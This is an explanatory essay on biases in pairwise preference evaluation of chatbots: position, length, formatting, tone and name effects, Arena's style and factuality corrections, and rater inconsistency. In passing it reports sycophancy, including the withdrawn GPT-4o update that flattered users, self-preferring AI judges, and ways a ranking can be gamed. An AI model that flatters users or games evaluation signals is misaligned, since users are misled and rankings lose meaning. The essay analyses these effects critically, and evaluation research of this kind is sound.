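Programmers choosing between pieces of code have shown a much larger position effect than the annotators and participants above. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for a popular code editor that suggests how to complete the code someone is writing. It shows two suggestions from different models, one above the other, where ordinary assistants show one at a time. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, which counts as a vote, or keeps typing to accept neither. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes.

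Users chose the top suggestion 86 per cent of the time. The system placed the models at random, so a difference in average quality can't explain a preference that large.

Chi and colleagues asked whether people accepted the top suggestion by reflex because it takes one key (Tab) instead of two. The median time before accepting it was 6 seconds, which they take as evidence against a reflex. But 6 seconds may only be long enough to read the top suggestion and find it acceptable. People who chose the bottom suggestion took a median of 9 seconds, and took longer when the two suggestions were more alike, which suggests they were comparing them. People who chose the top one showed no such pattern, so many of them probably never compared the two. A vote from someone who read only one suggestion can't show which was better. Swapping the keyboard shortcuts for some users would show how much the easier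 keystroke matters.

Randomising the order gave every model an equal chance of the top place, so the 86 per cent shouldn't favour any model in the ranking. However, the position effect does make the models look more alike. If the suggestions are equally good, a top-slot rate of 86 per cent corresponds to a g of about 1.8. Without a position effect, a model that scores 0.8 higher than another would win 69 per cent of the time. With this one, it would win about 93 per cent of the time from the top and 27 per cent from the bottom, an average of 60 per cent.

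Copilot Arena's ranking formula doesn't account for which response appeared on top. Its scores ranged from 0.07 for the best of ten models to −0.15 for the worst, so the best would beat the worst only 55 per cent of the time. The scores are probably this close partly because programmers took whichever response was on top.

### Which response finishes loading first

Counterbalancing the layout doesn't remove the effect of loading time. In a chat display where text appears as the model writes it, response B's two sentences about the year 1900 could be complete while A's bullets are still appearing. B would finish first on either side, so a rater might read it first regardless of the layout.

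Copilot Arena waits until both suggestions are ready before showing them, so neither appears before the other. But the longer programmers waited, the less likely they were to accept either suggestion, so slow pairs collect fewer votes. Chi and colleagues therefore chose fast pairs of models more often, while still using the others, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

They also estimated how a model's speed related to its chance of winning. The estimate for slower responses was −0.17, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.33 to 0.00, which is at most weak evidence of a disadvantage. Programmers saw both suggestions at the same moment and couldn't tell which had taken longer, so the association, if real, must come from something else that slower suggestions had in common.

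Holding responses back also removes speed from the comparison, although speed is part of what makes a coding assistant useful. A programmer who prefers the slower model's code in Copilot Arena might still choose the faster model for daily work.

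## Length, formatting, tone and the model's name

Without reading either response, a rater can see that response A about the year 1900 is longer than response B and has a heading and bullets. To find out which is correct, the rater has to notice that the two numbers differ, look up the rule for years ending in two zeros and apply it. That takes more work, and an unpaid voter gains nothing by doing it.

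Judging by appearance is often a sensible shortcut. Suppose the longer, tidier answer is right 60 per cent of the time when two answers contradict each other. A voter who always picks it does better than one who tosses a coin, and takes a few seconds instead of a minute. But voters who judge by appearance make the same mistakes, so their errors don't cancel out as coin-tossers' errors would. If a thousand of them vote on the 1900 pair, all thousand choose the wrong answer.

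### Length

Users of Scale AI's Showdown, who compare responses during their own chats, strongly favoured longer ones. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. (The two figures don't add up to 100 because of ties.) A response that much longer usually contains more information and may come from a better model, so this doesn't show that people like length for its own sake.

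Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve AI judges with human annotators on the same pairs of responses. The AI judges chose the longer response in 64.9 per cent of comparisons on average, and the annotators in 60.2 per cent. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than the annotators did.

The difference came from pairs with very unequal lengths. On overall quality, judges chose the longer response about as often as people did when the lengths differed by less than 25 per cent. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. The 1900 pair is of this kind, so an AI judge may favour the longer response more than a person would.

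The gap was 6.5 points on which response was more human-like, but only 1.4 points on which better followed the prompt. In Hindi, the annotators favoured longer responses 2.8 points more than the judges did. Applying the same length correction to every language and question would therefore make some verdicts less like human ones.

In these pairs, as in Showdown's, length and content varied together. Huo and colleagues ran a cleaner test by padding audio clips to add length without adding content. AI judges didn't prefer the padded clips, so an apparent preference for length may partly be a preference for what the extra words contain.

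Showdown's users also tended to favour the response that took longer to load, even after Scale AI adjusted for length and formatting. Unlike the programmers using Copilot Arena, they could watch both responses arrive. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but says something else about slow responses could explain the pattern.

### Lists, headings and bold text

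Most chatbots format their responses in Markdown, a notation that chat sites turn into headings, bullets and bold type. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) estimated how strongly each kind of formatting was associated with winning people's votes on Arena. The coefficients below are on a common scale, so a larger number means a stronger association.

| Feature | Length and formatting fitted together | Formatting only | Length only |
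|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

According to LMSYS's formula, if two models are equally strong, a response with a one-unit advantage in length wins about 56 per cent of the time. A response with a one-unit advantage in lists wins only about 51 per cent of the time.

The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the calculation leaves out length. Long responses tend to contain more lists, so a calculation without length attributes part of the effect of length to lists. For the same reason, responses with bullets may win more often even if adding bullets wouldn't help.

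Formatting can still matter a good deal for a particular model. Scale AI found that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, did not consistently use Markdown through OpenAI's API, and Showdown displayed their text unchanged. When Scale AI adjusted its ranking for formatting alone, o3 moved from ninth place to fifth. The unadjusted ranking may therefore have partly measured formatting that a developer could change with one line of instructions.

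### Tone and flattery

People also vote for cheerful responses. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort chatbot responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and calculated how often each tone won people's votes against the others. Very positive responses, which were enthusiastic and highly encouraging, beat neutral responses 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. Neutral responses, which were calm and factual, lost to every tone except negative.

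Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time. Arena suggests that some of these users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. It also suspects that neutral responses seem disengaged, especially in creative or open-ended conversations. The best tone seems to depend on the request, so the 64 per cent doesn't mean that response B would gain votes by praising the question.

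Arena's figures on cheerful tone can't show whether voters reward certainty, because "1900 had 366 days" and "I think 1900 had 366 days, but I'm not certain" could both count as neutral. At least one preference model has rewarded certainty. The model that Bai and colleagues trained gave a confident but wrong account of American elections a much higher score than an admission of ignorance.

Flattery is one form of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or praising users whether or not they deserve it. Kirk and colleagues found that training a model on people's preferences can make it more sycophantic. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on ratings people had given chatbots two years earlier. One version adapted to the individual user, and the other learned from everyone's ratings together. The 530 participants then talked to both versions, the original model, and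 a model that received a description of the user.

Participants preferred both trained versions to the other two models. The trained versions were more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. These traits changed together, so the preference can't be attributed to flattery alone.

The earlier raters saw responses from models told to stay under 50 words, a limit meant to keep length from influencing the ratings. Training on those ratings still made the models wordier.

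### The model's name

A voter who thinks highly of one company might trust the answer of 366 days more if that company's name appeared above it. Arena hides the names and also removes votes from conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering. These are fewer than 4 per cent of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). On Arena's video site, names appeared after two people had voted on a pair, and the ranking used only the votes cast before that.

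These precautions reduce the influence of names. To measure that influence, a site could show the same two responses to two groups of people, with the names swapped for one group. Any difference between the groups' choices, beyond chance, would be due to the names.

Hiding names doesn't remove every sign of which model wrote a response. Since March 2026, Arena has turned some ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that a model had an advantage in these votes if it came from the same company as the earlier responses, and Arena now corrects for this. Users may have preferred a familiar style, or the model may have done better with earlier text that resembled its own.

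AI judges can favour related models too. Mikhailov and colleagues looked at twelve pairings of a judge with either itself or a model from the same family. In nine, the judge favoured the related model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points more than expected from the choices of people and other judges. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for responses by GPT-4. The annotators knew the responses only as A and B. If the judges did too, they must have been reacting to something in the text.

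Models didn't always favour responses from their own family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

### Style control

Arena can adjust its ranking for length and formatting, a method it calls style control. LMSYS added a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + γz)))

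Here z measures how much longer response A is than response B, and γ measures how strongly voters favour longer responses. LMSYS calculates z as:

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the sum makes the measure proportional, so a 20-token difference gives z = 0.33 when the responses have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. LMSYS treats lists, headings and bold text the same way, gives each its own γ, and puts all four measures on a common scale.

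A computer then finds the scores and the values of γ that together make the recorded votes most likely. For a small example with length only, and without the rescaling, suppose models A and B meet 200 times:

| Pairs | z | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs of equal length | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 pairs where A's response is three times as long | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |

Without the adjustment, A has won 110 of 200 comparisons, or 55 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.20 in score.

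With the adjustment, the equal-length pairs determine the scores. Their z is zero and they split evenly, so r_A − r_B = 0 and Model A no longer has a lead. In the other pairs, a win rate of 60 per cent requires a total difference of about 0.405. Since the score difference is zero, γ × 0.5 must equal 0.405, so γ is about 0.81.

The adjusted scores estimate how often A would win if both responses were equally long. The table shows how the adjustment changed the rankings of five models in August 2024, when LMSYS introduced it.

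| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the adjustment for formatting than from the one for length, although length has the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends both on how much voters care about a feature and on how unusual the model's style is.

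### When style and substance go together

In the small example, suppose the 100 unequal pairs were answers to arithmetic problems. Model A wrote out its working, got more of the problems right and won votes because it was right. The votes are the same as before, so the calculation gives the same γ and removes a lead that A earned. LMSYS acknowledges this problem with a similar example, in which reasoning step by step makes an answer both longer and better.

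The data can also lack the comparisons needed to separate the two explanations. If A's response had been three times as long as B's in all 200 pairs, and A had won 60 per cent of them, the votes would be fitted perfectly either by a score lead of 0.405 with no preference for length or by equal scores with a γ of 0.81.

When Arena ranks many models, votes on other pairs determine γ. Arena applies the same γ to A, whether A's extra length is useful working or repetition. The adjustment removes the average benefit of length, which can be too much for one model and too little for another.

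Style control also can't correct for features it doesn't measure. The four features LMSYS chose don't include tone, and Arena's later analysis of sentiment and emojis changed the order of the models again.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, which could deal with some of these problems. A site could remove the bullets from a response without changing its content, then show each version to a random half of voters. Any difference in votes would then come from the bullets.

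The coefficients seem fairly steady. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that they changed little over time in votes from April to July 2025. But in August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently when models could search the web, and it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search.

That decision implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) fits that reading, since it appeared in December 2025 at a separate web address for the ranking without style control. Arena's changelog doesn't include the default for text or, up to 26 October 2026, any change to it. The text ranking therefore probably still adjusts for style, but it is worth checking the setting before quoting a position.

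### Arena's factuality measure

Style control doesn't detect false statements. If a model's whole answer is the false statement "1900 had 366 days," it has no extra length or formatting to adjust for. Arena added a factuality ranking in July 2026 that checks for errors directly.

Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and extracts the claims in each response that someone could check on the web. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response with the higher average probability wins the comparison on factuality, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win. Arena fits one set of scores to both these results and the human votes, giving factuality a weight of 25 per cent.

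A response that makes no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true and beats one whose claims are false. A model could therefore do well on factuality by saying nothing. The human votes are meant to prevent this, since people rarely prefer an empty answer.

Arena has checked more than 2 million claims, and about 87 per cent of those from ordinary text conversations were true. Models that people preferred tended to be slightly more factual, but the relationship was weak. When Arena raised the weight on factuality, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level.

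Averaging lets a response partly offset a wrong answer by adding true claims. Suppose response A to the 1900 question makes five checkable claims. Four have a 95 per cent probability of being true, and the fifth, that 1900 had 366 days, has a 5 per cent probability. A averages 77 per cent, while response B, whose claims are all sound, averages 95 per cent. If A adds five more true facts about calendars, its average rises to 86 per cent and the gap halves, although its answer is still wrong.

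Arena's ranking applies its factuality correction only when readers select it under "Corrections" in the filters, according to *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). Arena warns on the same page that the checking is pedantic, and that most people would prefer a detailed answer that is 90 per cent true to a very short one that is entirely true, unless the stakes are extremely high.

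### Bias or part of quality

The argument that style is a bias assumes that a vote should show which response serves the user better, and that putting an answer in bullets doesn't make it serve anyone better. If both assumptions hold, votes won by bullets are mistakes, and a ranking should correct for them.

Whether the starting premise rules out style depends on the question voters answer. If they are asked which response is more truthful, choosing one because it has bullets is a mistake. But Arena asks which response best fits their needs, and one of those needs is that it be easy to read.

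Layout adds nothing to the answer to the 1900 question, where the user needs a single number, but numbered steps in a recipe help a cook who keeps looking away from the screen. The evidence that style wins people's votes is weaker than the coefficients suggest, because the estimates from Arena and Showdown come from responses that also differed in content.

Those who count style as part of quality can point out that clear presentation is useful in itself, and can argue that a well-presented answer is also more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt provide some support for the second claim, though only from AI judges and questions with known answers. When they ranked models using only pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with a ranking by accuracy, compared with about 0.8 for all pairs. The more accurate models apparently also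 gave answers that looked better to the judges. Correcting for style changed the rankings little.

This makes appearance a useful clue to correctness, but only as long as better-looking responses are also more likely to be correct. Training models to win votes can weaken that link, because teaching a model to add headings is easier than teaching it which years were leap years.

The right ranking depends on what someone will do with the model, though neither ranking measures how often the model is wrong. A person choosing a chatbot to talk to will read its responses as they appear, so the unadjusted ranking includes something they care about. A developer who wants a model to fill in a database will discard the headings, and has more reason to look at the adjusted ranking.

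### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The version that had done well on Arena was a different one, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

The site said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, said it would add the downloadable version, and changed its policies. Meta acknowledged that it had optimised the version on the site, and the ordinary version did significantly worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

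Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a similar account on a podcast quoted by Willison (2025). He said the released model ranked lower because Meta had not tuned it for the site.

The experimental version's style accounted for at least some of its success. When Arena adjusted for length, formatting, emojis and tone, the experimental version and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. This adjustment has the same limits as any other form of style control, so it can't show how much of the version's appeal came from style rather than substance.

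The people who voted for the experimental version presumably did prefer its responses, but the ranking was misleading because readers could think those votes were for the model they could download. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires a company that wants an early score for a model it is about to release to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

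The rules don't stop a company from tuning the public version itself to win votes, and Arena lets companies test several unreleased variants first. The Decoder reports that when critics objected to such testing in 2025, Arena replied that helping models suit millions of people's preferences was a good thing. That defence is reasonable if people vote for what serves them, but it is much weaker for a question like the one about 1900, where many voters may prefer the wrong answer.

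### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

OpenAI's explanation concerns thumbs ratings more than side-by-side choices. ChatGPT users can press thumbs up or thumbs down under a response to rate it on its own, without comparing it to another. OpenAI had begun to use these ratings as an additional reward in training. It thought that this change and others had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

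OpenAI had tested the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, before releasing it. Such a test, often called an A/B test, gives different groups different versions of a model and compares the results. OpenAI listed thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures it looks at in these tests, but it didn't give separate results. Side-by-side choices may therefore have contributed to the favourable result. OpenAI didn't name them as a cause of the sycophancy, so the case is poor evidence against pairwise comparison.

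Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy, and the company released the model because the other results looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

If someone wrongly tells a chatbot that 1900 had 366 days and it agrees, they have an obvious reason to press thumbs up. They might prefer that response even after seeing a second one that disagreed. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked to four models side by side and preferred the two more sycophantic ones.

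## Whether raters hold the preferences they report

Suppose four raters all choose response A, the long answer that gives 366 days for the year 1900. Their labels are identical, but their reasons may not be:

- One rater has a settled preference for explanations with headings and bullets, and would choose A again next week.
- Another has never thought about how such an answer should look. She notices A's bullets and decides that thoroughness matters, but on another day she might notice B's brevity and choose that. She has constructed her preference on the spot.
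- One has no opinion about either response and clicks A to get to the next pair. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude.
- The last prefers B but has misread the instructions and thinks he is marking the worse response. His label is an artefact of the instrument, meaning the screen, question and instructions that produced it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out these four types in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and argue that developers should find out which type they have before combining labels. Settled preferences are suitable for training, while constructed ones need caution and perhaps a better question. Non-attitudes should count for little or nothing. If a label is an artefact, the developer should fix the instrument or screen the raters.

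The idea of a non-attitude comes from political surveys. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many of the answers looked almost random, which suggested that people without an opinion had answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. But a confusing question could also produce unstable answers, so instability alone doesn't show that someone lacks an opinion.

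Paul Slovic's "The Construction of Preference" (1995) describes people who may care about the outcome but have no complete ranking in mind. When asked, they work out a preference from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. The students in Hsee's study did something similar, offering a programmer a salary that depended on whether they also saw another candidate.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that many raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about this problem in judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

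### Testing for consistency

A single label can't show which type it is, so Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. A developer can repeat the same item later, change its wording but not its meaning, reverse the order of the responses, or compare a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value. They take changes over time as a sign of non-attitudes and changes with wording as a sign of constructed preferences. These signs overlap, because constructed preferences may also change over time.

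The first test was tried on PRISM, an earlier collection of chatbot ratings by Kirk and colleagues. It turned up 44 cases in which a person gave the same response to the same prompt, from the same model, scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of these, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a real but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time.

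The scores show that people were inconsistent, but the classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called the greeting a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes for the same reason. But someone might give a stock greeting 10 points because they have grown tired of it. Cases also only had to match on prompt, response and model, so the rest of the conversation may have differed. And because the researchers selected cases for inconsistency, 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are.

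Leaving out the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But the raters were scoring single prompts from 0 to 100, not choosing between pairs of responses. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. A rater who scores everything 13 points lower will put more prompts below the midpoint of the scale, but will still make the same choice between any two items. The 18.6 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many pairwise results would change.

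Ghafouri and colleagues based the figure on ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They compared this with the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A rater who finds one privacy question harmless and another appalling would count as inconsistent, even though they could firmly hold both views.

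In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The choice of raters can therefore change the majority verdict, but the excluded raters may still have had opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether excluding them would improve a preference model.

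### Choosing between the same pair again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether people's preferences between chatbot responses stay the same. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which used personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68 per cent. The figure was 73.9 per cent where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6 per cent where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance.

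*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. The earlier *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time in controversial cases.

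The kidney figures can't be compared directly with the 32 per cent of choices between chatbot answers that changed, because they measure how often people gave their less usual answer. If someone gives their less usual answer 20 per cent of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time. People choosing between chatbot answers may therefore be no less consistent than people making the hardest kidney choices.

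### The choice-blindness experiment

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone tells them they chose the response they had actually rejected. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for failing to notice such a switch. In the original choice blindness experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Participants pointed out only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time.

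Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each read 20 contexts from Anthropic's HH dataset and chose the better of two responses shown side by side. After ten of the choices, Wu asked for written reasons on a new page, which showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

In four of these ten trials, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected. The other response was no longer on the screen, and no "A" or "B" label revealed the swap. The 50 participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so by Wu's definition 91 per cent of the swaps went undetected. Thirty-nine participants never objected.

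To see what participants had done in the other trials, Wu had language models compare the written reasons with both responses. The models' input didn't show which swaps participants had detected.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Reasons that fit the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
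| Reasons that fit the response on the page | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Wu reports that someone checked all the classifications by hand, but also says that human validation of a sample would increase confidence in them.

The clearest cases of choice blindness are the 42 in which people defended the response they had not chosen. One participant was given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that mentioned Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

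In 69 trials, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they apparently remembered something about it even though they didn't mention the swap. Some may have written from memory and barely looked at the response on the page.

Participants clicked on a response before the swap, and an ordinary annotation system would have recorded that click correctly, so the 91 per cent is not the share of preference labels that are wrong. Someone can choose carefully and still fail to notice a substitution afterwards. The experiment is better evidence about written reasons, because a developer who asked these participants to explain their choices would have received 42 explanations that fitted the wrong response.

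### Why people might not object

Some participants may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and each saw eight swaps. They pointed out 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. The researchers later explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. They identified 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't clearly reported.

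Nine of the ten people who never objected said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they didn't mention, which Grassi and colleagues take as a sign of surprise.

The later identifications are indirect evidence, because someone looking at a pair again might realise only then that they would never have chosen the picture they had given reasons for choosing. But even that would suggest a fairly stable preference between the two.

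Wu's results also suggest that some people were reluctant to object. In a questionnaire after the task, nine people who hadn't objected to any swap described what had happened. Wu counted detections more strictly than Grassi and colleagues, who accepted a clear reference to the original choice, whereas Wu required an explicit statement that the response was the wrong one. If all 69 explanations that fitted the original choice were clear enough to meet the looser standard, the detection rate in Wu's experiment would rise from 9 to 43.5 per cent.

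Inattention could explain many of the other trials. A participant who had skimmed both responses would be unlikely to notice a swap, and would probably write something like "Good response. I like it". Wu found that people's reasons after undetected swaps were as long as their reasons in normal trials and took as long to write. This makes it less likely that people were rushing only on those trials, but they could have been skimming throughout.

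Weak preferences are another likely cause. Participants' choices matched the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close. Someone who barely preferred one response has little reason to object when the other is presented as their choice. In Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice. Participants may also come to prefer the other response. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in earlier studies sometimes came to like the swapped-in option more.

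Poor memory probably mattered too. Grassi and colleagues ran a second experiment with black-and-white photographs of unfamiliar faces, which are hard to remember. Participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't clearly reported, compared with 115 of 138 for the colour photographs. Wu's participants had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred, with no "A" or "B" label and without the other text in view. Wu points out that professional annotation sites often keep both responses on screen.

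A follow-up experiment could separate some of these explanations. Participants would rate their confidence before each swap. Half would then see both responses, with the one they hadn't chosen highlighted as their choice, and half would see only the one they hadn't chosen. If the first group objected much more often, memory was a large part of the problem. Everyone could then choose between the original pair again. Participants who missed the swap but repeated their first choice would have kept their preference.

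### Swapped labels in training

Wu then tested how wrong labels affect a preference model, using the HH dataset of about 160,000 training pairs. Before training, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of the pairs. The swaps were not based on the 50 participants' mistakes.

Wu tested the trained models on 8,552 other pairs whose labels had not changed. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scored the chosen response higher. The score margin is the average amount by which the chosen response outscored the rejected one.

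For DeBERTa, the smaller of two models, the margin fell by half when Wu swapped an estimated 16.3 per cent of the labels. For Gemma-2-2B, which is about 23 times larger, it took 32.6 per cent. Accuracy fell much more slowly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20 per cent and 4.5 with 30 per cent. Someone who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the problem.

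The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this difference. Suppose people choose the better response in 69 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.8. Swapping 30 per cent of the labels at random lowers the share to 0.69 × 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.3, or about 58 per cent, which corresponds to a gap of 0.31. The better response still has the higher score, so the accuracy measure counts the pair as before.

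A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. If every score difference halved, the responses would stay in the same order, and a developer could restore the margin by doubling the scores. But swapping labels also changed the order. Models trained with 10 per cent of labels swapped ranked 11 per cent of test pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on the original labels. With 30 per cent swapped, the figure was 20 per cent. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs. The swaps also made the models rely more on length. With 30 per cent swapped, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

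Swapping labels did much more damage when the two responses had similar scores. Wu swapped 30 per cent of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. The margin stayed largely intact after swapping the pairs with the largest differences, but nearly disappeared after swapping those with the smallest. DeBERTa's ranking reversed on 23 per cent of test pairs in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

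Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what the model learns, which is true when the labels are correct. Training adjusts the model for each pair in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the labelled winner. For a clear pair with P at 0.95, this is 0.05, and for an even pair it is 0.5. But if the label on the clear pair is wrong, P is 0.05 and the adjustment is 0.95, so each swapped clear pair should push the model further in the wrong direction than a swapped close one. A fuller explanation may be that the other 70 per cent of the data still has enough evidence about obvious differences to outweigh the wrong labels on clear pairs, but little to teach the model about subtle differences when every close pair has the wrong label. Wu didn't test this explanation.

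People probably make more mistakes on close pairs, but not as many as in this test. A rater who guesses on a close pair will pick the worse response about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group. To make that many mistakes, raters would need a consistent bias, such as always choosing the longer response when they can't decide.

### Inconsistent choices as probabilities

Inconsistent choices can still be useful. Thurstone's scale and the Bradley-Terry model both allow for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for constructed preferences. If someone chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, they have a weak preference for A that a developer can measure and may reasonably use in training. In the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1.

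Very different behaviour can produce the same percentage. The table shows how often four imaginary raters choose response A when it is on the left and when it is on the right.

| Rater | A on the left | A on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a weak preference for A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Firmly prefers A, but clicks left without reading half the time | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Has no preference and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
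| Has no preference and always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A rater who always clicks left would look perfectly consistent if a developer repeated a pair in the same order. Reversing the order would reveal the habit, but the developer needs both kinds of repeat to tell a position effect from a weak preference.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines repeated pairs with an attention check. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were, saw some pairs again much later in reverse order, and received some pairs of identical responses. They gave the identical pairs the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. A developer collecting preferences could also include identical pairs and offer a tie button, since nobody who reads two identical responses should prefer one of them.

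The number of repeats a developer needs depends on what they want to detect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, because they will give the same answer twice only half the time. A rater who makes their usual choice 95 per cent of the time will give the same answer twice on about 90 per cent of pairs. But a rater with a 75 per cent preference on every pair will repeat their answer only 62.5 per cent of the time, and distinguishing them from someone who guesses takes about 120 repeated pairs at the usual statistical thresholds.

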